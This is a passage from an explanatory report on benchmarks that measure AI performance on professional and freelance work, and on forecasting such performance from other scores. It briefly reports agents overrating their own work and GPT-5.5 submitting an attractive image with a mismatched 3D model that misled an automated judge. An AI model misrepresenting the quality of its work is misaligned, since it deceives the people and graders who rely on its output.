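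People also find such work hard to judge. Two experts agreed on the better product only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval and reports Elo ratings computed from head-to-head comparisons. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 1861, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In a later Artificial Analysis list, Opus 5 ranked fifteenth with 1730, although the model had not changed. Elo ratings can therefore rank models within one list, but comparing ratings from different dates or versions of a test doesn't measure progress.

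OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Tests in which the model must find the facts

Three benchmarks from 2026 require the model to do more of the job. They differ from GDPval, and from one another, in what the model starts with, how long the work is and what counts as success.

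| Test | Starting material | Length | Success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A prompt with the files it refers to | About seven hours for an expert, on average | Experts rate the product at least equal to the professional's | 47.6% at launch |
| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of messages, transcripts and data files | Projects of several weeks | Every criterion met | 3% in June 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | A professional's own assignment | Hours to weeks | A complete, correct product | 45.9% on version 1.1 |
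| GDPx | A simulated workplace, in finance with about 2,000 files | Up to eight hours for the model | Varies by field; all or nothing in finance and law | 19.3% in November 2026 |

In AA-Briefcase, by Artificial Analysis, the facts a model needs may be scattered, as in an office, across a chat thread, an email and a data export that no one has connected. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed files or delivered unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that became visible only when several sources were combined, the kind of mistake a reader of the finished report is least likely to notice. Opus 5 later moved 146 Elo points ahead of Fable 5, so its work should win about 70% of direct comparisons with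 Fable 5's.

A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam to test predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed 1,490 assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufactured part. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 26.2%. On the hardest assignments, the systems averaged 2.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed all of them.

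By the autumn, scores on 122 public tasks in a revised version were much higher. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. The tasks differ, so the rise from 26.2% is only a rough sign of progress. The order of the leaders is not reliable, because Carbon completed only four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (56 against 52) and the standard error on 122 tasks is about 4.5 points. With partial credit, Carbon scored 77.4%. On that measure, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable 5.2's tasks because a different model had taken over during the run.

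SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Finance and law lowered this average because nearly every model scored exactly zero in both. In one finance task, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the information it needs among roughly 2,000 files. All fields count equally, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine.

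Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Both scores somewhat understate ability because the models' safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

#### Why the scores are so low

Some low scores on these tests partly reflect strict grading. Surge AI's GDP.pdf asks models 100 office questions that can be answered entirely from the supplied documents, and counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. The best score Surge AI first reported was 25%, by GPT-5.5, which met 77% of the individual criteria. The best score in the later leaderboard, Surge AI's *GDP.pdf*, is 35%. So even when a model has the facts, all-or-nothing grading can keep its score well below GDPval's 47.6%, for the reason the legal benchmark showed.

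Some of the difficulty comes from how the tasks are selected. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. If the designers look for such tasks, a best score of 12% mostly shows that they found them, and does not show how often a model would manage an ordinary day's work in finance. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the 14 companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, who are more likely to buy data for skills their models lack.

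Epoch AI avoided this selection by using its own staff's regular work, which nobody had chosen to make models fail. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard they apply to colleagues (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two newer models did not meet the standard for employees either, although they led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample.

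### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of freelance projects that clients paid for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, worth $143,991 in total. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models, audio editing and data analysis.

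Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. A month earlier, experts had rated nearly half of Opus 4.1's work on GDPval as good as a professional's. Both benchmarks compare a model's product with a paid expert's, so the gap comes from the kind of work they test. GDPval's products are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require a model to operate design software and notice when the result looks wrong. In 45.6% of the failed projects the work was of poor quality, often at the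 level of a child's drawing, and in 35.7% it was incomplete. Some had corrupt files, or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

The rate then rose slowly, and after that very fast. The project counts in this table follow from the published rates.

| System | Accepted projects, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% |
| Manus, best at launch in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
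| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% |

Fable 5's rate was first reported as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects by then, and that the rate would be 14.6% if all the others failed. With every project graded, the rate was 15.8%, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Reports in November put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. From the launch to that point, the best rate doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

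Part of this rise comes from larger budgets and a better setup. The first agents had at most $30 to spend on each project. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave most models $50, and gave Fable 5 $150 because it costs more to use. Each had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, when the project needed it, a powerful graphics chip. Because agents were too optimistic about their own work, as models had been about their own bad proofs in 2025, a second agent inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had this newer setup, so better models explain a much larger share of the rise from 6.3% to 15.8% than of the rise since launch.

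The way the work is graded matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% and GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while the human evaluators gave them 8.3% and 6.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but badly misjudged their rates. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator along with a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore strong evidence only if people graded the projects, as they did for Fable 5.

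In its benchmark reviews, Epoch AI gives the Remote Labor Index the verdict "Not enough info", which falls between verified and flawed. An accepted project also does not necessarily mean the client would be satisfied, since clients often change their minds and ask for revisions, and the index leaves out projects that require talking to them.

### What beginner tests could have said about the rise

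When the index appeared, the best models were already close to the top score on school mathematics, short programming exercises and licensing questions, and they have stayed there. Models with almost the same beginner scores have therefore completed 2%, 16% and 41% of the freelance projects.

Beginner-level scores could not have tracked that rise, and GSM8K or HumanEval results would have been almost no help in choosing an agent for freelance projects in 2026.

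The beginner scores did a little better as a forecast. Anyone who argued in 2023 that models able to solve school problems would later do paid work was right about the direction. But the scores didn't indicate when this would happen, and they would have been equally consistent with the rate staying at 2.5% for ten years.

Direct comparisons of work on the freelance projects gave earlier signs of progress that neither the beginner tests nor the automation rate could show. Scale Labs also had evaluators compare one AI's product with another's, and newer models regularly won while nearly all of them were still failing nearly every project. The automation rate was at its floor, with three systems tied at 2.5%, so it could not rank them, just as a saturated test cannot rank models at its ceiling.

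Time horizons, which helped to forecast progress in software, do not predict which freelance projects models can complete either. The Center for AI Safety found that the automation rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancer's hours increased, whereas it would have fallen if longer projects were harder for models. Models could produce digital art that takes a person many hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

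### How much work the tests cover

GDPval's 44 occupations are about 5% of the 867 in the US government's classification, but they account for a much larger share of wages because OpenAI chose large occupations in large sectors. Each has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public one. If a model did as well as the professional on half the tasks in an occupation, the standard error would be about 9 points with 30 tasks and 22 points with five. The overall score is fairly precise, but a claim about one occupation, such as "AI can do 60% of a paralegal's tasks", would need far more tasks from that occupation.

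Hua and colleagues warn that a benchmark may be named after a whole profession but test only a small part of it. They suggest describing the work by activity instead, and they grouped the tasks in the US government's occupational database into 18 activities that recur across jobs, such as analysis and record-keeping. An activity label alone is not enough, because a table of figures compiled from reports may be an analysis in one office and a check on someone else's work in another, and the two have different standards.

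Other benchmarks deliberately leave out some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical work, projects whose results take a long time to judge, and anything that requires direct contact with the client. GDPx excludes government, real estate and insurance because SemiAnalysis expects AI to earn less there. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, and concluded that AI should become more useful as scores rise. But they thought even a high score would not show that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

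Test designers leave out conversations with clients because these are hard to reproduce and grade, but Barton expects skill in these conversations to matter more as models take over the structured part of accounting. If that happens, the tests will cover a shrinking share of accountants' work, even as models' scores on them rise.

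## Forecasting professional performance from other test scores

Chance can strongly affect field-by-field comparisons of beginner and professional tests because each comparison includes only a handful of models. Leaderboards with scores for hundreds of models on the same dozen benchmarks allow a more systematic check. Researchers can use them to calculate how well a model's other scores predict its score on a benchmark that imitates paid work.

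### Holding out one benchmark at a time

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested such forecasts using a copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It covers 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu calls four of the 12 benchmarks economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (jobs done by typing commands to a computer) and two tests in which the model uses a company's tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight cover areas such as graduate-level science, research coding, physics and long documents. The prediction test uses only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12.

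Zhu's procedure, leave-one-benchmark-out prediction, works like this for GDPval:

1. Remove the GDPval scores from the table.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. On the other four groups, fit a formula that turns the 11 remaining scores into a GDPval score.
4. Apply the formula to the group set aside, and compare its predictions with the real GDPval scores.
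5. Repeat until each group has had its turn, then start again with the next economic benchmark.

The measure of success is again R², which here compares the errors of the predictions ŷ with the errors of someone who always guesses the average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

| What the formula uses | R² on the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size, no test scores | 0.46 |
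| The average of the 11 other scores | 0.77 |
| Three underlying factors estimated from the 11 scores | 0.81 |

A plain average of a model's other scores accounts for 77% of the variation in its work-like scores. The typical error is just under half a standard deviation, about the gap between a model in the middle of the list and one that beats two thirds of the list. Using several factors adds four percentage points, but this gain is less certain. It appears with the simple linear formulas, which fit best, but reverses with formulas built from decision trees.

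The 77% figure is too generous as an estimate for beginner-level tests. When GDPval is the target, the predictors include the other three economic benchmarks, which also imitate work. Zhu notes that withholding all four at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it. None of the 12 benchmarks is at beginner level either. The science questions, for example, are graduate-level and come from the hardest part of GPQA. School mathematics would have added very little, since the leading models all score near the maximum on it.

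For GDPval alone, the three factors explained 88% of the variation, but six models did clearly worse than would be expected from their other scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick fell furthest short. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse at legal research and mathematical proofs than would be expected from its scores on short-answer tests.

### A general factor that rises with the calendar

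The predictions work because nearly all scores rise and fall together. Across Zhu's 12 benchmarks, the average correlation between two tests is 0.79, and every correlation is positive. Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in schoolchildren's marks in 1904 and explained it by a single general ability. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, estimates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the observed correlations. Zhu extracted three factors, and the leading one accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under a rule that Zhu had set in advance.

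A test's label seems to matter little for how it ranks models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, all made up of single questions answered without tools, and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Rankings from "reasoning" tests matched those from "knowledge" tests about as well as they matched each other. Summarisation was the exception among the capability tests.

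In Desai and colleagues' regression on the correlations between pairs of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or a language model as judge) had about twice the weight of sharing a concept, 0.275 against 0.138. When they distinguished only between tests with a language-model judge and all others, the effect of the concept disappeared. The effect of format helps to explain why GPT-4 did so much better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions than on its essays. It also makes a high correlation between two tests graded by a language model less trustworthy, since part of it may come from the grader's preferences.

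A general factor alone is not enough to answer the ranking question, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu reports that Ryan Kearns (2026) had earlier found a single factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation on another leaderboard and tracked model size, measured by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values). When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. It accounts for about half of the variation between models on the main factor (R² = 0.505).

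A standard formula gives a rough idea of what is left once date is removed. If tests x and y correlate at r_xy, and each also correlates with release date d, their correlation among models of the same age is

r_xy·d = (r_xy − r_xd · r_yd) / √[(1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²)].

If every benchmark correlated with release date as strongly as the main factor does, r_xd and r_yd would both be 0.71, the square root of 0.505. Two tests related only through release date would then correlate at about 0.5. Controlling for date would reduce the observed correlation of 0.79 to (0.79 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.58. One test would then explain 33% of the variation in another among models released together, compared with 62% across all models. Individual benchmarks probably correlate less strongly with date than the factor does, in which case the reduction would be smaller.

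Zhu's own adjustment had an effect in the same direction, but the estimate is imprecise. Removing the date trend lowered the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop fell just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set beforehand, and its confidence interval runs from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease.

None of this is a problem for forecasting, because later models are trained with better data and methods, and a trend over time includes that real progress. For ranking models, Zhu recommends comparing those released around the same time.

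### Cheap tests that predict expensive ones

Professional benchmarks are expensive to build and run, so researchers have looked for cheap substitutes. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a test for each of 43 occupations in GDPval by having a small OpenAI model play a worker in that occupation and write 50 requests the worker might send to a chatbot. Ten models answered the requests, and another language model compared each answer with one from o3-mini. The full set of questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while the researchers estimate that GDPval's cost at least $500,000.

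For each occupation, the study ranked the ten models on its own test and on GDPval. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.67. General benchmarks predicted GDPval rankings less well overall, but they were still relevant. The occupational tests did as well or better in most comparisons, and only seven of nine results were statistically significant. If a general test can predict as well as one written for the occupation, much of the predictive power comes from the general factor.

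With only ten models, a rank correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations narrows this less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in each. All ten came out between December 2024 and August 2025, so release date explains less here than on Zhu's leaderboard. But they range from cheap, fast models to flagships, which score differently on most tests. The requests are also single messages to a chatbot, whereas a GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

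Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested beginner questions more directly in *PACE*, which aimed to predict scores on four benchmarks for agents. They started with about 60,000 short questions from 19 benchmarks, including HumanEval, a similar set of short Python exercises called MBPP, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, as well as harder sets such as GPQA. For each of 14 models, they used the other 13 to pick the 100 questions that best tracked the agent scores, fitted a formula, and predicted the score of the model they had left out.

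| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions with web access) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

A hundred short questions therefore put two models in the right order about five times out of six. A sample of agent tasks that does equally well costs roughly a hundred times as much. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error and the weakest correlation, which suggests that the 14 models have similar scores on it, so even a poor predictor would have a small error.

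Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs, 65 involved understanding images and only 7 involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handle short coding questions, so these no longer separate them, while visual puzzles still do. Short questions can therefore predict which models will fix bugs better without resembling bug-fixing. A beginner's coding test is a much weaker predictor, even though it resembles bug-fixing much more.

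A predictor of this kind depends on the models used to choose its questions. It relies on differences among 14 models from 2025 and early 2026. Song and colleagues warn that it may fail for models with a different design or training, and they recommend reselecting the questions from time to time. Because the questions are chosen from 60,000 using only 13 models, some will also track the agent scores by chance. Even an accurate prediction of a benchmark score doesn't establish that the work would be acceptable, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

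### Human experts on the same scale

Correlations say which model is ahead, but the level question needs a human reference point. The obvious place to put one is a scale on which all the benchmarks meet. Anson Ho and colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's running measure of progress, is closely related to it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

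1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same form as the one METR uses for time horizons, with difficulty in place of task length. Overlap between tests links models that never took the same one. If an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new model took tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects them.

A capability of 2.54 is hard to interpret on its own, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and included groups of people in the calculation as if they were models.

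| Group of people | Capability | Nearest model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus, slightly higher |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, equal |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | GPT-5, slightly lower at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

By this estimate, the best models passed field experts in 2025. The Lab extended the trend in a straight line and expected the models to match top performers in October 2027, with a confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

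"Expert" here refers to the people who took the test. Answering chemistry questions is a much narrower task than a chemist's job, even for someone with a doctorate, and the Lab says that scoring at expert level does not mean a model can replace an expert. The Lab also has little human data, with two to four scores for most groups. Its figure for top performers is based on two scores of 90%, one by a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on the MATH benchmark and one by a leading player on GeoBench, a test of geographical guesswork. Models were near the top of MATH by the end of 2024 and had already matched the medallist's score, so the high value of 4.53 probably comes mostly from GeoBench.

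Human scores on the same test can differ between studies by more than the gap between two generations of models. In the Lab's table, experts scored 81% on the hardest part of GPQA in one study and 70% in another. The forecast also became outdated quickly. The Lab cited FrontierMath as one of two hard benchmarks showing that elite performance was still out of reach, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

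The scale puts people in the expected order only because the Lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average person scored above the field experts. The calculation treats a test as difficult if models do badly on it, as they had on common-sense tests. Average people had taken those tests and done well, whereas the experts' scores came almost entirely from science exams.

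### Easy for people and hard for models

That reversal reflects a wider problem with reading a model's score as one would a person's. An earlier *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou and others, 2024), compared several generations of models, all now long out of date, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Questions that people found harder were generally harder for the models too. But the newer models had improved mostly on hard questions, and they could not be relied on to get every question right, even at the lowest level of difficulty.

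For more recent models, the order of tasks by difficulty still differs from the human order, though the examples now involve more advanced tasks. GPT-5.4 was far better at writing olympiad proofs than at recognising false theorems, and agents on the Remote Labor Index produced elaborate digital art but failed at transcribing music. If such failures are random, scores on one set of tasks are of little use for predicting performance on the next, but if they follow an order that differs from the human one, a forecaster can try to learn it.

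### Predicting success from what a task demands

A later study by the same research group, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), found that models' results follow fairly regular patterns. The researchers wrote 18 scales, with levels from 0 to 5+, to rate what each question demands of whoever answers it. The scales include logical and quantitative reasoning, attention, knowledge of five broad fields, and features such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five human raters.

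The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities in the same units as the demands, so a forecaster can compare the two.

One example is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters. Its abilities are 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the grade-school test, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities. The model should therefore do well on GSM8K, and it scores 90.5%. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, require levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scores 13.3% on them.

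The same profile shows why a beginner test gives little information about expert work. If the model's quantitative ability dropped from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, according to Zhou and colleagues. The score would fall sharply only if the ability dropped to 1. A high GSM8K score therefore shows that a model is comfortably above level 2, but not how far above. In a related paper, Jonathan Prunty and others use the high jump as a comparison, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights.

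To test how well the scales predict performance, Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each model that estimates the model's chance of success from a question's demands. They measured the program's discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

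| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 points |

The method is less accurate outside its training data but still useful. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The demand scales were better at estimating how many questions in a new batch a model would get right than at predicting which ones. A discrimination of 0.75 means that, given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the program still ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

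These are exam questions, and the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024. The collection has very few questions above level 5, so the scales stop at about the level where expert work begins. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an extension. The study also didn't cover anything like a legal assignment with 57 criteria or a freelance project, where a model has to keep track of many demands for hours.

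*Agent psychometrics* (2026) brings this kind of forecasting closer to real work by predicting which tasks coding agents will complete on four benchmarks. Predictions based only on the problem description were less accurate than predictions that also used the state of the code, the tests and the correct solution. This suggests that much of a professional task's difficulty comes from context that isn't in the request and that short tests leave out. But the correct solution exists only after somebody has done the work, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to give a new job to an agent.

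Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, asked people what their jobs require. They surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in the job and divided 100 points among the five mental abilities that each activity needs most. A model's suitability for an activity is then the weighted geometric mean of its abilities, which for abilities θ and weights w that add up to 1 is

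S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₖ^wₖ.

A model with equally weighted abilities of 4 and 1 scores 2 instead of the ordinary average of 2.5, so a serious weakness counts for more. The weights reflect how much an ability matters for an activity, not the level it requires. An accountant and a brain surgeon might give attention the same weight but need very different amounts of it. The score can therefore suggest where to try a model first, but it is not a probability of success, and Prunty and colleagues say that it does not replace a trial. The employees also gave similar answers across activities, so the weights do little to distinguish one activity from another. None of the test questions used to estimate abilities reached level 5, and few reached level 4.

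### Benchmarks and gaps

The predictions so far are of scores that a model could have earned on the day of the study. Forecasting when models will do a whole job takes more than a benchmark score, because no benchmark covers the whole job. The best-known attempt accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It forecast when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers.

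The "benchmarks and gaps" method first estimates when the best models will saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks by METR. It then lists the differences between RE-Bench and the real job. Real projects last longer, involve larger codebases, give less feedback along the way and require skills specific to one company, and the AI has to be cheap and fast as well as capable. For each gap, the forecasters estimate how long models will need to close it after closing the previous one, with a wide range of uncertainty. A simulation then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and adds them up, allowing for AI to speed up the research as it improves, to produce a range of possible dates.

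Unlike a plain extrapolation of a benchmark, this method makes the extrapolation step explicit, as Kane asks of any argument from a test score. It also shows how little of the forecast comes from the benchmark. If saturation is 6 months away and there are five gaps of 4 months each, the forecast is 26 months, and 20 of them are judgement. If the gaps take half as long, the forecast becomes 16 months, and if they take twice as long, 46. Measuring the benchmark more precisely would hardly narrow this range. The list of gaps may also be incomplete, and forecasters can only guess how much time to add for any missing ones. The forecast could also be too long, since models may cross several gaps at once, and adding the gaps up would then count the same progress more than once.

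A critique from 2025 by the blogger titotal concentrated on the assumptions about time horizons, which enter the forecast as one of the gaps. The forecasters gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, all later doublings together with it take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d,

and the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. With a first doubling of four months, that date is 40 months away, whether the horizon today is ten minutes or ten hours. The starting point, which is the part that researchers have measured, then has surprisingly little influence on the forecast. Recent data have been kinder to the forecasters than to the critics on one point, since horizons did lengthen faster in 2025 and 2026 than the earlier trend implied. A faster trend is still different from one that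 reaches infinity.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its authors now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, the author with the shortest forecast gave a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. Such an estimate comes from professional work itself, so it requires less guesswork than a saturated benchmark, but it covers a single employer in the field where developers have worked hardest to improve AI.

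## What evidence would support or refute the inference

The AI Futures Project's forecast names a year, 2027, so events can prove it wrong. People who infer expert ability from beginner scores rarely make predictions that can be tested this way. For each of the three questions, the table gives one observation that would support the inference and one that would count against it.

| Question | Would support it | Would count against it |
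|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Later models meet a fixed expert standard by a date named in advance | The date passes and the best models still fall well short |
| Ranking | Among models released together, those with better beginner scores do work that professionals judge to be better | Professionals' judgements show no such pattern, although the beginner scores were far enough apart to reveal one |
| Level | Models and people with the same beginner score do about equally well on the same professional tasks | One group does much better than the other |

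A forecast that expert performance will follow beginner-level scores can be refuted only if it includes a date. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023, and the best legal AI system now completes about a fifth of Harvey's assignments. That result doesn't refute a forecast that AI will eventually complete the rest, or a forecast that it never will. In mathematics, near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier came about three years after near-perfect scores on GSM8K. A forecast of the same lag for law would have been wrong by this spring, at least under all-pass grading.

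A correct forecast is only weak evidence that beginner scores predict expert performance if a simpler rule would have done as well. Models have improved at nearly everything since 2021, so "expect improvement everywhere" would also have predicted expert mathematics and expert hacking. Beginner scores support the inference only if they help predict which fields will reach expert level first, or how soon. Models nearly saturated tests of school mathematics, short programming exercises and medical licensing questions in 2023 and 2024, yet how close they now are to expert standards differs greatly across the three fields.

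One field in which models clearly perform at a different level from people with the same benchmark scores is enough to refute a general claim that the two groups perform alike. Accounting is such a field. GPT-4o did far worse than licensed accountants on month-end closes, although its predecessor had passed their exam. This comparison becomes harder to make as models improve, because fewer people have matching scores. Very few students, for example, can match the models' near-perfect scores on the AIME.

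### Saturation

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) from chance alone. On a 200-question test, that is 1.2 percentage points for a model at 97%. A model at 95% has answered four fewer questions correctly. If the two models differ only on those four questions and are equally good, the same model would still get all four right one time in eight, just as four tossed coins all land the same way one time in eight, so these scores aren't enough to rank the two with any confidence.

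*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. It found that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Benchmarks with questions written by experts took longer to saturate. Secret questions made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks used them.

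A single benchmark's grade is less reliable than the overall count. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately shrink large tests in their formula, so that 200 questions count as about 14. When they used the true sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on their five-step scale, though their ranking changed little.

Range restriction does more damage than the noise. Suppose beginner and expert scores correlate at r across a wide range of models, and a study looks only at models whose beginner scores spread u times as widely. The study should then find a correlation of about

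r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

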